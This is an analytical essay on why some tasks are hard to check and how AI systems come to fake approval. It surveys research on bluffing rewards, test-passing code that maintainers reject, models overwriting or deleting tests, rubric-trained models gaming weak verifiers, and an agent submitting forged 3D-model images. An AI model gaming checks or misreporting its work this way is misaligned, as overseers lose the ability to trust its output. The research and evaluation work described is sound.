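Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He notes that checking can take as much work as doing the task, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. He adds that preparation can make checking easier, since an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark.

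In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike defends the broader principle that evaluation is easier than generation. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but once somebody points out a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth rejects the idea that checking is generally easy. He expects that research into almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, fridge or flip-flops, would reveal faults he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know what to look for when he bought them, so the manufacturers had no reason to do better. A comment under the post gives the example of code from a contractor. A tool can prove that the code meets a precise specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code.

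Other commenters replied that a buyer doesn't need a perfect fridge, only one worth the money, and that a careful reviewer can send back anything too hard to follow. Those are fair answers to Wentworth's household examples, which are guesses about what research would find. But they don't address work that a reviewer wrongly feels sure about, which is what successful faking produces.

Whether faking approval is easier than earning it depends on how long the work takes to check compared with the time the evaluator will give it, not compared with the time honest work takes. A market report might take a month to research, a day to check and an hour to make up. An evaluator with ten minutes may approve the invented version, even though checking a report is far easier than producing one.

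### Six tasks compared

| Task | What a quick check can settle | What it leaves open | When mistakes tend to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual research | Whether it is clear and cites real work | Whether the idea is right or useful | Years later, if ever |
| Business strategy | Whether the figures add up | Whether it beats the alternatives | Months or years later, mixed with luck |
| Medical answer | Whether it matches standard guidance | Whether it suits this patient | Days to years later |
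| Literature review | Whether the cited papers exist | Whether it misreads or omits important ones | When a specialist reads it |
| Bug fix with tests | Whether the tests pass | Cases that the tests don't cover | When someone runs those cases |
| Formal proof | Whether it proves the formal statement | Whether the statement means what its author intended | When someone examines the statement |

Wei's view fits the last two rows well because someone has done most of the checking work in advance. Only part of a literature review is easy to check. Looking up a reference takes a minute, but finding what the review left out may mean repeating the search.

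A medical question often has a right answer that the evaluator cannot observe. Many patients recover whatever advice they get, so one recovery is weak evidence of the advice's quality. The research behind the answer can also be hard to judge. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes reading a paper on what drives inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics but cannot reliably tell from one paper whether its result is correct.

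Strategy is also hard to check because it is difficult to assign blame for a failure. In another example from the same discussion, 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product, and it fails at launch. The person who made the backup yellow connector can't tell, even in hindsight, whether that part was at fault. A company that follows a bad strategy and does badly may likewise be unable to tell whether the strategy was at fault, and it cannot rerun the year with a different plan.

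Conceptual research fits Wentworth's view best. Checking takes a lot of effort even for written mathematical proofs, where experts agree on the standard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes how the First Proof project used 30 expert referees for 39 AI submissions, with two or three on each. Looser arguments may have no shared standard. One commenter found it funny that so many smart people disagreed about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers.

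### Tests that find faults but cannot rule them out

A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a passed test doesn't show that it is right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, built a reward around this gap. A model had to say whether a program was correct. Saying "correct" earned b, with no check. Saying "buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays, while an honest bug report succeeds with some probability p. Bluffing therefore pays when

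b > p × r.

One model's bug reports succeeded 73.5% of the time before training. If a successful report received a reward of 1 and a failed one received 0, that model would get more reward on average by bluffing once the reward for answering "correct" exceeded 0.735.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on both sides of this line, in seven set-ups based on logic problems, code and school mathematics. No run that started on the honest side ended with the model mostly taking the unchecked reward. Some runs that started slightly on the wrong side also stayed honest or recovered, because the model got better at giving valid evidence before bluffs replaced its honest attempts. When the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability fixed at the model's initial success rate, improving no longer increased the reward, and every run that started on the wrong side ended in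 bluffing.

The experiment measured these crossovers in an unusually clean case, since the researchers set the rewards and never punished a bluff. It also shows a limit to raising the reward for honesty. When the reward for reporting a bug was three times the break-even amount, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

AI-written code can pass real test suites without deserving approval. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written bug fixes that had passed automated tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four developers reviewed 296 contributions, and that many rejections were for code that didn't work properly rather than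 for style. The result measures how much bad work passed the tests, but not how much of it was faked, since some failures may be honest errors. The AI agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests for one fix, so a different fix that solves the same problem may fail them.

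### Machine-checked mathematics

Approval comes closest to guaranteeing correctness in a language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that this statement matches the mathematical question.

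*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Leaving out the condition that the set is non-empty makes the statement false. Another plausible-looking version is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it just as it would accept a proof of the real theorem.

Such mistakes occur in practice. Ammanamanchi and colleagues scanned 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, including false statements and assumptions that contradict each other. The versions overlap, so these figures don't give an error rate. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) looks for questions that have one right answer but for which Lean accepts proofs of two different answers. This method found faults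 in 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had formalised and in 5.4% of statements from openly available models. It misses a wrong statement if the provers don't find two such proofs.

AI review can miss wrong statements. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise the theory of machine learning, three wrong statements passed several rounds of AI self-review before a human found counterexamples.

A system can take advantage of this only if it influences the choice of statement. Adamczewski and Bloom prevent that by fixing each statement in advance and accepting only proofs of exactly that statement. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Erdős's problems, reviewed the statements that a program had translated. The original question may still be unclear. In one Erdős problem, an earlier AI system disproved the statement under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, while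 the problem remains open under a third.

The kernel can have faults of its own. Lean's September 2026 release notes report fixes for three that AI testing had found (Lean, 2026). But such faults are rare and specific, and it is otherwise very hard to get a false proof accepted.

Errors can get through more easily when a person approves a written explanation because the formal version passed. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but some intermediate results differ. One lemma requires control of four extra derivatives of a function in the written version and five in the Lean version. The researchers also asked GPT-6 Astra to put a wrong written proof about a cubic polynomial into Lean,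 and the model repaired the error and returned a correct proof.

*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system for checking students' proofs, found this problem mainly in incorrect steps, where it does the most harm. Experts judged the system's handling unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the system automatically corrected a student's small error because Lean could not process it, so a student could get a pass for a wrong step.

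### The order in which faking should start to pay

Other things being equal, conceptual research should be the first kind of task where faking approval works better for an AI system than earning it. Business strategy should come next, then medical answers and literature reviews, then bug fixes, and last formal proofs of a statement the evaluator chose. The later a task comes in this order, the more fakes evaluators can catch before giving a rating, and the more easily they can justify a very low rating when they catch one.

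How tasks rank in the middle of the order depends on the evaluator. A patient may accept a medical answer that a doctor would reject at once. The crossover can also differ between kinds of fakes within one task. In a literature review, an invented reference is easy to catch, but a biased selection of real ones is not.

Conceptual work is at the top of the order, but if evaluators can't tell good conceptual work from bad at all, they will give honest and fake work the same rating. Faking then only saves effort, so thin work is more likely than elaborate forgery. Forgery can raise the rating only if evaluators recognise some signs of quality but can't check whether they are genuine.

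Many reported cases come from coding, which doesn't fit the prediction that faking appears first on tasks that are hard to check. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models overwriting tests, deleting checks and ending programs early to get a pass. One reason is that coding agents can often change the test itself, whereas a model writing a strategy memo can't change the market results that would test its advice. Heavy training on code may also contribute, as may pass-or-fail scoring, which penalizes a caught cheat only lightly.

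Researchers find fakes most easily where checks are good. If a system produced 100 fakes in each of two domains, and researchers could detect 90% in one and 10% in the other, the second domain would look safer even though 90 of its fakes had gone undetected. Researchers have also built more tests for work that is easy to grade. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* points out that real-world tasks often lack short right-or-wrong answers, even when they require a lot of reasoning.

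Counts of known cases therefore cannot establish the order. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* contains an account that fits the order better. It reports that models oversell their work mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program, but this account is based mainly on one researcher's experience.

### Uncheckable tasks or weak models?

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) argues that a task can look uncheckable because models are still bad at it. In the post, 12 models from different years try to reproduce an experiment in AI debate. In the original experiment, a judge sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argues for the correct digit and another for a false one, and each chooses pixels to reveal. A correct program has to train the judge and make the debaters plan their moves.

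The post sets 14 requirements for a correct program and scores three attempts by each model against them. GPT-3 quickly lost track of the task. GPT-4 Turbo often left placeholders for the hardest parts. Programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the debaters cooperate instead of compete. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 substantially reproduced the experiment.

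Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023, the attempts were so poor that an automatic check could barely have told them apart, and the task might have seemed unsuitable for training. According to the post, the obstacle was the quality of the attempts, not the nature of the task.

This is good evidence that a single pass-or-fail verdict can hide progress, but it comes from one task that is mostly code. The author could write the 14 requirements because a published paper already described what to build, and no such description exists for a new idea in conceptual research. The intermediate attempts also suggest that better work can be harder to check for a while. Anyone can see that GPT-3's program is hopeless, but finding one missing minus sign takes careful reading.

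Researchers could use human work to test whether a task is hard to check or only looks that way because models are weak at it. They could give expert evaluators strong human-written strategies or research papers, mixed with copies containing serious hidden flaws. If they reliably spot the flawed copies, the task is checkable, and weak models may explain why it looked otherwise. If they can't, better models alone will not make the task checkable.

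Researchers could also keep outputs from successive models on the same tasks, and compare quick ratings with later ratings by experts who have more time and don't know which model wrote what. If the tasks only looked uncheckable, the experts should agree with each other more as the work improves, and the quick ratings should increasingly match theirs. If the tasks are hard to check, the experts may keep disagreeing even about the best work, or the quick ratings may rise more than the experts' ratings.

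Some work can be checked later, such as a strategy memo with predictions that someone scores after six months. For skills with no such test, *Benchmarking real work* suggests measuring performance on a larger project that depends on them. For example, an agent with an ambitious but clear research goal has to prioritise, and poor priorities should make it less likely to reach the goal. Success would not show which decisions were good, but it would be harder to fake than a persuasive plan.

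## Whether polish improves faster than substance

If AI systems improve at presentation faster than at being right, quick ratings will rise faster than the quality of the work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has the impression that this is already happening.

The premise is that the approval a system gains from presentation rises by more than the approval it gains from correctness, either during training or from one generation of models to the next. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found an early case in which training on feedback raised people's approval of answers that were still wrong, but one case doesn't establish a trend across later models.

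Polish would bring the crossover closer mainly when it helps bad work pass for good, so that evaluators catch fewer fakes. With Steinhardt's ratings, if clearer writing adds 0.3 points to both honest work and uncaught fakes, the break-even success rate rises only from 90.9% to 91.4%.

### Measuring style and content separately

To test the premise, researchers could collect answers to the same questions from an older and a newer model. Experts with plenty of time would establish which answers are correct. Editors would then rewrite each answer in the other model's style without changing its claims, and each evaluator would see only one version. Suppose evaluators approved these shares of the answers (the figures are invented):

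| | Older model's style | Newer model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 75% |
| Wrong answers | 30% | 45% |

Suppose the older model gets 60% of the questions right, and evaluators approve 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They then approve 54% of its answers overall. If the newer model gets 70% right, and evaluators approve 75% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, overall approval is 66%. Better answers in the old style would have raised approval by 4 points, to 58%, while the old answers in the new style would have raised it by 9 points, to 63%. By this measure, polish improved faster than substance between these two models. The approval rate for wrong answers also rose by half, which makes faking more attractive. Repeating the comparison over several generations would show how quickly style and correctness each raise approval.

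It is hard to change an answer's style without changing its content. An editor can remove headings without altering the claims, but making a hesitant answer confident changes what it tells the reader. A cleaner method is to fix the conclusion in advance and have a model write every version. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which an AI adviser recommended one of six rankings to people making investment decisions. The researchers independently varied the adviser's manner of speaking and the framing of its arguments, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. A test of the premise would need the same design, but with right and wrong advice instead of the two framings.

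### What preference votes mix together

Ordinary preference votes are far more common than experiments of this kind. On Compar:IA, a website backed by the French government, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of these votes, covering 116 models.

Answers with more bold text won more often. After controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, a one standard deviation increase in the use of bold was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. After also controlling for length and language, the increase in odds was 11%, equivalent to a 52.6% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. More varied vocabulary had a somewhat stronger association, at 16.8%.

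These small advantages add up over many votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The site's live leaderboard has its own adjustment for length and formatting. Turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

The adjusted ranking may not be the true one, because each vote compares two whole answers that differ in both style and content. The adjustment removes a bias if bold text sways voters whatever the answer says, but it removes part of the answers' quality if better answers are also better organised. Models that formatted more heavily had higher ratings before the adjustment, with a correlation of 0.60, but either explanation would produce that.

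Zilinskas and colleagues compared the ranking with the seven capability tests they could use that involve no voting, but the results did not settle whether formatting is only a bias. If it were, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to the tests. Agreement instead fell slightly for all seven, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The tests also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose positions had changed so much.

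Voters seem to rely on appearance when they have little else to judge by. In conversations with a single question, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 3.1% in longer conversations, where voters had seen more of each model's work. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies the formatting of answers with the same content. That would measure the effect of style at one point in time, but researchers would still have to measure the effect of correctness and repeat both measurements over time.

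### When polish carried information

Evaluators were sometimes right to trust good presentation. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a difficult action can reveal a hidden quality. The action works as a signal only if it is so much harder for poor performers than for good ones that only the good ones find it worthwhile.

Suppose that a tailored job application is worth $10 to the applicant in better prospects. Writing it takes $4 worth of a skilled worker's time and $15 worth of an unskilled worker's. Only skilled workers write one, so an employer can rely on it as a sign of skill. Now suppose that a writing tool cuts both costs by 90%, to $0.40 and $1.50. The unskilled worker's cost is still higher, but both are now far below $10, so everyone sends a tailored application and the employer can no longer use it to identify skilled workers. A signal therefore separates the two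 groups only if the reward for sending it falls between their costs.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this kind of collapse on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, based mostly on how closely each one addressed the job. They also had click data showing how long most workers spent reading the job description and writing the proposal.

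Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, workers who spent longer on a proposal generally tailored it more closely to the job, and those who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. They spent only about a minute and a half on average, but a tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when bids averaged about $149.

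In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it later averaged 11.9 on the tailoring scale, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool's users, those who spent more time tended to score lower. By 2024, a standard deviation of tailoring was worth only $14.85, even though scores had become more spread out. The value of each point had dropped from about $9 to about $3. The scores also stopped predicting five-star completion. Effort still predicted it, but employers could no longer see that effort in the proposal.

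Other things also changed over those years, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show that writing tools caused the whole decline. To isolate their effect, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Stafford's newsletter essay on the study, *When trusted signals collapse*, presents these figures as changes that actually happened on the site.

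Polish that takes little effort to produce does not always mislead evaluators. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standardised passages that recruiters gave little weight. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) use a formal model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* to show that applicants' access to AI can increase or decrease evaluators' screening mistakes.

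The employers on Freelancer.com also adapted, which counts against the simplest form of the premise. Proposals became more polished, but the same amount of polish did less to win employers' approval. Employers may also have switched to other criteria. Using data from Upwork, a similar site, Siddiq and Zhang's *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026) found that in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, workers' skills and experience came to matter less to clients, and price more. Clients may have stopped trusting profiles, or AI may have narrowed the real differences between workers.

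An evaluator used in training may adapt more slowly than an employer, who finds out whether the job got done. Someone who rates an answer for a few minutes often never learns whether it was right. A reward model trained on last year's comparisons will keep rewarding last year's signs of quality until its developers retrain it. Meanwhile, the language model can learn over thousands of attempts what earns a high score.

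A language model also fails Spence's condition in a way that job applicants did not, because it can produce headings, fluent sentences and a confident summary about as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. These features therefore give little help in telling its good answers from its bad ones. They may still help an evaluator choose the better of two models, if stronger models also write better, but that wouldn't justify relying on them to judge the chosen model's answers.

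### Training for persuasion

Political persuasion provides better evidence on how persuasiveness and accuracy change together, because researchers have measured both in the same conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. An AI model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

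The researchers tried several ways to make models more persuasive. In one, they trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion and used it to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. In another, they trained models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations. They also compared two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, that differed in their later training at OpenAI.

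| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, within the margin of error | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Instructions had a similar effect. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it lowered the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

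The researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, so that size was the main difference between them. Persuasion rose by 1.8 points with ten times as much computation, and the larger models were also reliably more accurate. General capability therefore improved both, while methods that selected for persuasion tended to improve persuasion at the expense of accuracy. The experiment doesn't show which improved faster with size, because opinion change and accuracy are measured in different units.

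The models do not seem to have persuaded people by making false claims. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for that number, they found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded more. When they told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that models made more claims than they could get right, and participants rarely noticed the inaccurate ones.

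This applies only partly to judging work. The participants gave their opinions on questions that mostly have no correct answer, and nobody asked them to look for mistakes. A programmer reviewing code can run it and will reject it if it crashes, so we can infer little about code review from the sizes of the effects. The mechanism is more relevant to literature reviews and strategy memos, where an evaluator may take many specific claims as a sign of thorough research while checking few of them. An evaluator who checked even a random few and marked the work down heavily for errors would give a system a reason to make fewer claims and get them right.

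### How fast substance is improving

The premise would fail if correctness improved faster than presentation, and AI systems have recently made rapid progress on real work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each result with the professional's version and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported that Claude Fable 5 had the best result in July 2026, at 16.1%.

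Better models and better set-ups both contributed to the increase. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project.

Polish alone is unlikely to explain a rise this large. It could not have hidden many of the failures in 2025, such as an 8-second video for a client who wanted 8 minutes. Evaluators found that 36% of the submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. A system that now delivers the whole video in a file that opens has improved in substance.

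But the index itself relies on fairly quick human judgements. Evaluators in Mazeika and colleagues' study took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. As obvious failures become rarer, the remaining flaws will take longer to find, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex.

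The July tests offer the closest thing to direct evidence that the appearance of AI work can improve faster than its substance. The Center for AI Safety, which helped to create the index, tried replacing the human evaluators with AI graders that it had calibrated on work by older models. Human evaluators had put the success rates of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at 8.3% and 6.3%. According to 新智元, the AI graders overestimated the first by a factor of about 2.5 and the second by a factor of nearly three, which would put both at roughly 20%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted forged images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself could discover the forgery.

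The newer models therefore improved much more according to the weaker evaluator than according to the stronger one. Polish may not be the only reason, because the graders struggled to operate professional software and so could have missed flaws even in plain-looking work. The comparison also doesn't show how mistaken the human evaluators were.

People who know a job well can be harder to satisfy. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met its standard for an employee. The maintainers in METR's study were similarly strict about fixes that had passed automated tests. Neither result refutes the progress on the index, because models can be improving rapidly while their acceptance rate is still low. If polish is improving faster than substance, specialists who spend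 a full day reviewing each accepted project should find that a growing share did not deserve to pass.

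## How partial checks push gaming onto what is not checked

Few evaluators can spend a full day on each piece of work, so most check a few specific things. A grader might check whether a medical answer lists the warning signs of a stroke, but not whether the answer is too long to be useful. Length is then an unchecked dimension, an aspect of quality that matters to the evaluator but does not affect the judgement. Rewarding a system for what the checks cover can make the rest of its work worse.

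### Rewarding part of a job

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed this problem for employees. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. Which side is right depends on how much the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's effort.

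Some invented figures show how. An extra hour on tested skills is worth $10 to the school, an extra hour on untested skills is worth $15, and the scores show exactly how many hours went into tested skills. Without a bonus, the teacher does some of each. A bonus of b dollars per tested hour leads the teacher to add b hours, each more tiring than the last, so that the extra effort costs the teacher b²/2 dollars in all. If each added hour displaces s hours of untested teaching, the school and the teacher together gain

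(10 − 15s) × b − b²/2.

The bonus itself cancels out, because one side pays what the other receives. The gain is greatest when b = 10 − 15s.

| Effect of one more tested hour on untested teaching | Best bonus per hour | Joint gain from the best bonus | Joint gain from a $10 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds half an hour | $17.50 | $153 | $125 |
| None | $10 | $50 | $50 |
| Displaces half an hour | $2.50 | $3 | −$25 |
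| Displaces 40 minutes | None | $0 | −$50 |

In the third row, a $10 bonus adds ten tested hours worth $100, but it displaces five untested hours worth $75 and costs the teacher $50 in effort. This bonus would be ideal if it displaced nothing, but here it is worse than no bonus. A bonus a quarter of that size is slightly better than none. The general formula also gives a lower bonus if the scores are noisy and the employee dislikes risk.

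Holmström and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how careful the work is, and careless work is worthless. If the builder can move hours freely between care and speed, the homeowner should pay a flat fee. A builder on a flat fee is willing to work some hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for care. Any bonus for speed would lead the builder to spend all those hours on speed.

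Training has no equivalent of a flat fee, but developers can weaken the incentive by stopping training early or by penalising drift from the starting model more heavily. The model then keeps more of its original habits, which have the same role as the teacher's willingness to teach untested skills without a bonus.

### The distortion index

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies this theory to the AI agent described earlier, which divides limited effort among N dimensions of quality while the evaluator's score responds to only K of them. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the score drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the evaluator's real goals. If a dimension has weight w in those goals and weight r in the score, the agent acts as if its weight were

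λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluator checks it, and (1 − λ)w if not.

Dividing this by w gives the distortion index, D. Every unchecked dimension has the lowest possible index, 1 − λ. Wang and Huang prove that an agent never puts more effort into an unchecked dimension than the evaluator would want, that it normally puts in less, and that the work is worth less to the evaluator as a result.

For example, suppose that three dimensions of a medical answer matter equally (w = 1), that λ is 0.6, and that quality in each dimension grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, the agent would spend 10 of its 30 units of effort on each.

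| Dimension | Weight in the score (r) | Distortion index (D) | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2 | 1.6 | 23.9 |
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Concision | Unchecked | 0.4 | 1.5 |

A dimension's index is informative only by comparison with those of the other dimensions, because the dimensions compete for effort. If the score's weights on completeness and correctness were 10 and 1.1, correctness would have an index of 1.06 but receive less than one unit of effort. The paper treats an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort and an index below 1 as a sign of too little, which is not true in general.

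Wang and Huang propose calculating it before deployment by measuring how the reward model responds to each dimension and asking experts how much each one matters. But someone has to list the dimensions first, and they are most likely to leave out those nobody thought to check.

### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang also argue that gaming gets worse as agents gain tools, such as a browser or a database. An agent has to use each tool and combine tools correctly, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. If every pair matters, an agent with five tools has at least 15 things to get right, and an agent with 50 tools has at least 1,275. Three checks per tool would cover everything for the first agent and 12% for the second. Coverage falls towards zero unless the number of checks grows with the square of the number of tools.

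The paper's assumptions imply that coverage falls, but not that distortion must grow as a result, as the paper claims. In this model, an evaluator that checks nothing gets the ideal division of effort, much like the homeowner who pays a flat fee. Suppose λ is 0.5, all dimensions matter equally, and the score covers just one of them, at its true weight. The agent moves 30% of its effort to the scored dimension when there are two dimensions, but only 3% when there are 100. The damage depends more on how strongly the score rewards what it covers, and on how much worse the neglected dimensions get, than on how many there are.

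An evaluator could try to cover everything with one overall score. Wang and Huang argue that such a score counts as a single dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator is, because it compresses all the others into one number. This confuses the information in a score with the incentives it creates. A student who sees only a total exam mark can't tell which topic went badly, but neglecting any topic still lowers the total. An overall score that gave every dimension its true weight would cause no distortion. In practice, an evaluator forming an overall impression may overlook some dimensions or respond to polish.

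Another assumption of the model is that effort on one dimension does nothing for the others. In practice it often helps, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more correct and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that effort on checked dimensions may then improve unchecked ones, which weakens the distortion without removing it. But effort on one dimension can also harm another. Every fact that a system adds to make an answer more complete also makes it less concise, even if the system has effort to spare.

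### Training on medical and science checklists

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when developers train a model on checklists. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Another AI model, the verifier, decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the share of the total weight carried by the criteria it marked as met.

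The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science questions. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the verifier had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that the whole panel rejected.

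| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak verifier, then, the model was mostly learning late in training to fake approval, by getting credit that a verifier that read the answers properly would have withheld. Models with two and four times as many parameters showed the same rise in medicine, so greater size neither caused the problem nor fixed it.

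The verifiers made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they inferred something the answer never stated, and when the answer was on the right topic but missed the specific point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in almost the same proportions.

Stopping training early would have helped. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the model trained with the weak verifier did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the verifier's scores kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign using the trained model itself. They had it write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. That likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of when the panel's scores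 peaked.

Better verification did not make up for what the rubrics left out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric. When the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. It also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities:

| Quality | Change after training |
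|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Concision | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The smallest loss came in science with the strong verifier, where the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

A possible explanation is that criteria rewarding an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that required the verifier to confirm a claim or penalised unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it can mislead. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

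Mahmoud and colleagues describe this link as correlational because they did not retrain the model on rubrics with different weights. They ran each configuration only once, and all the judges were AI models. Such judges are known to favour long answers, but that bias would have helped the trained model, so it can't explain the result.

The causal evidence is firmer for verifier errors. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the reward by adding a bonus for answers that contained self-praise, and kept the rest of the training the same. Training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus.

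Performance can get worse even on dimensions that a rubric covers. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that scores on some dimensions fell systematically as the total rubric score rose, because training favoured the dimensions with the most criteria. The distortion index predicts this for a dimension that the evaluator checks but rewards too little.

### When checking part of a claim is enough

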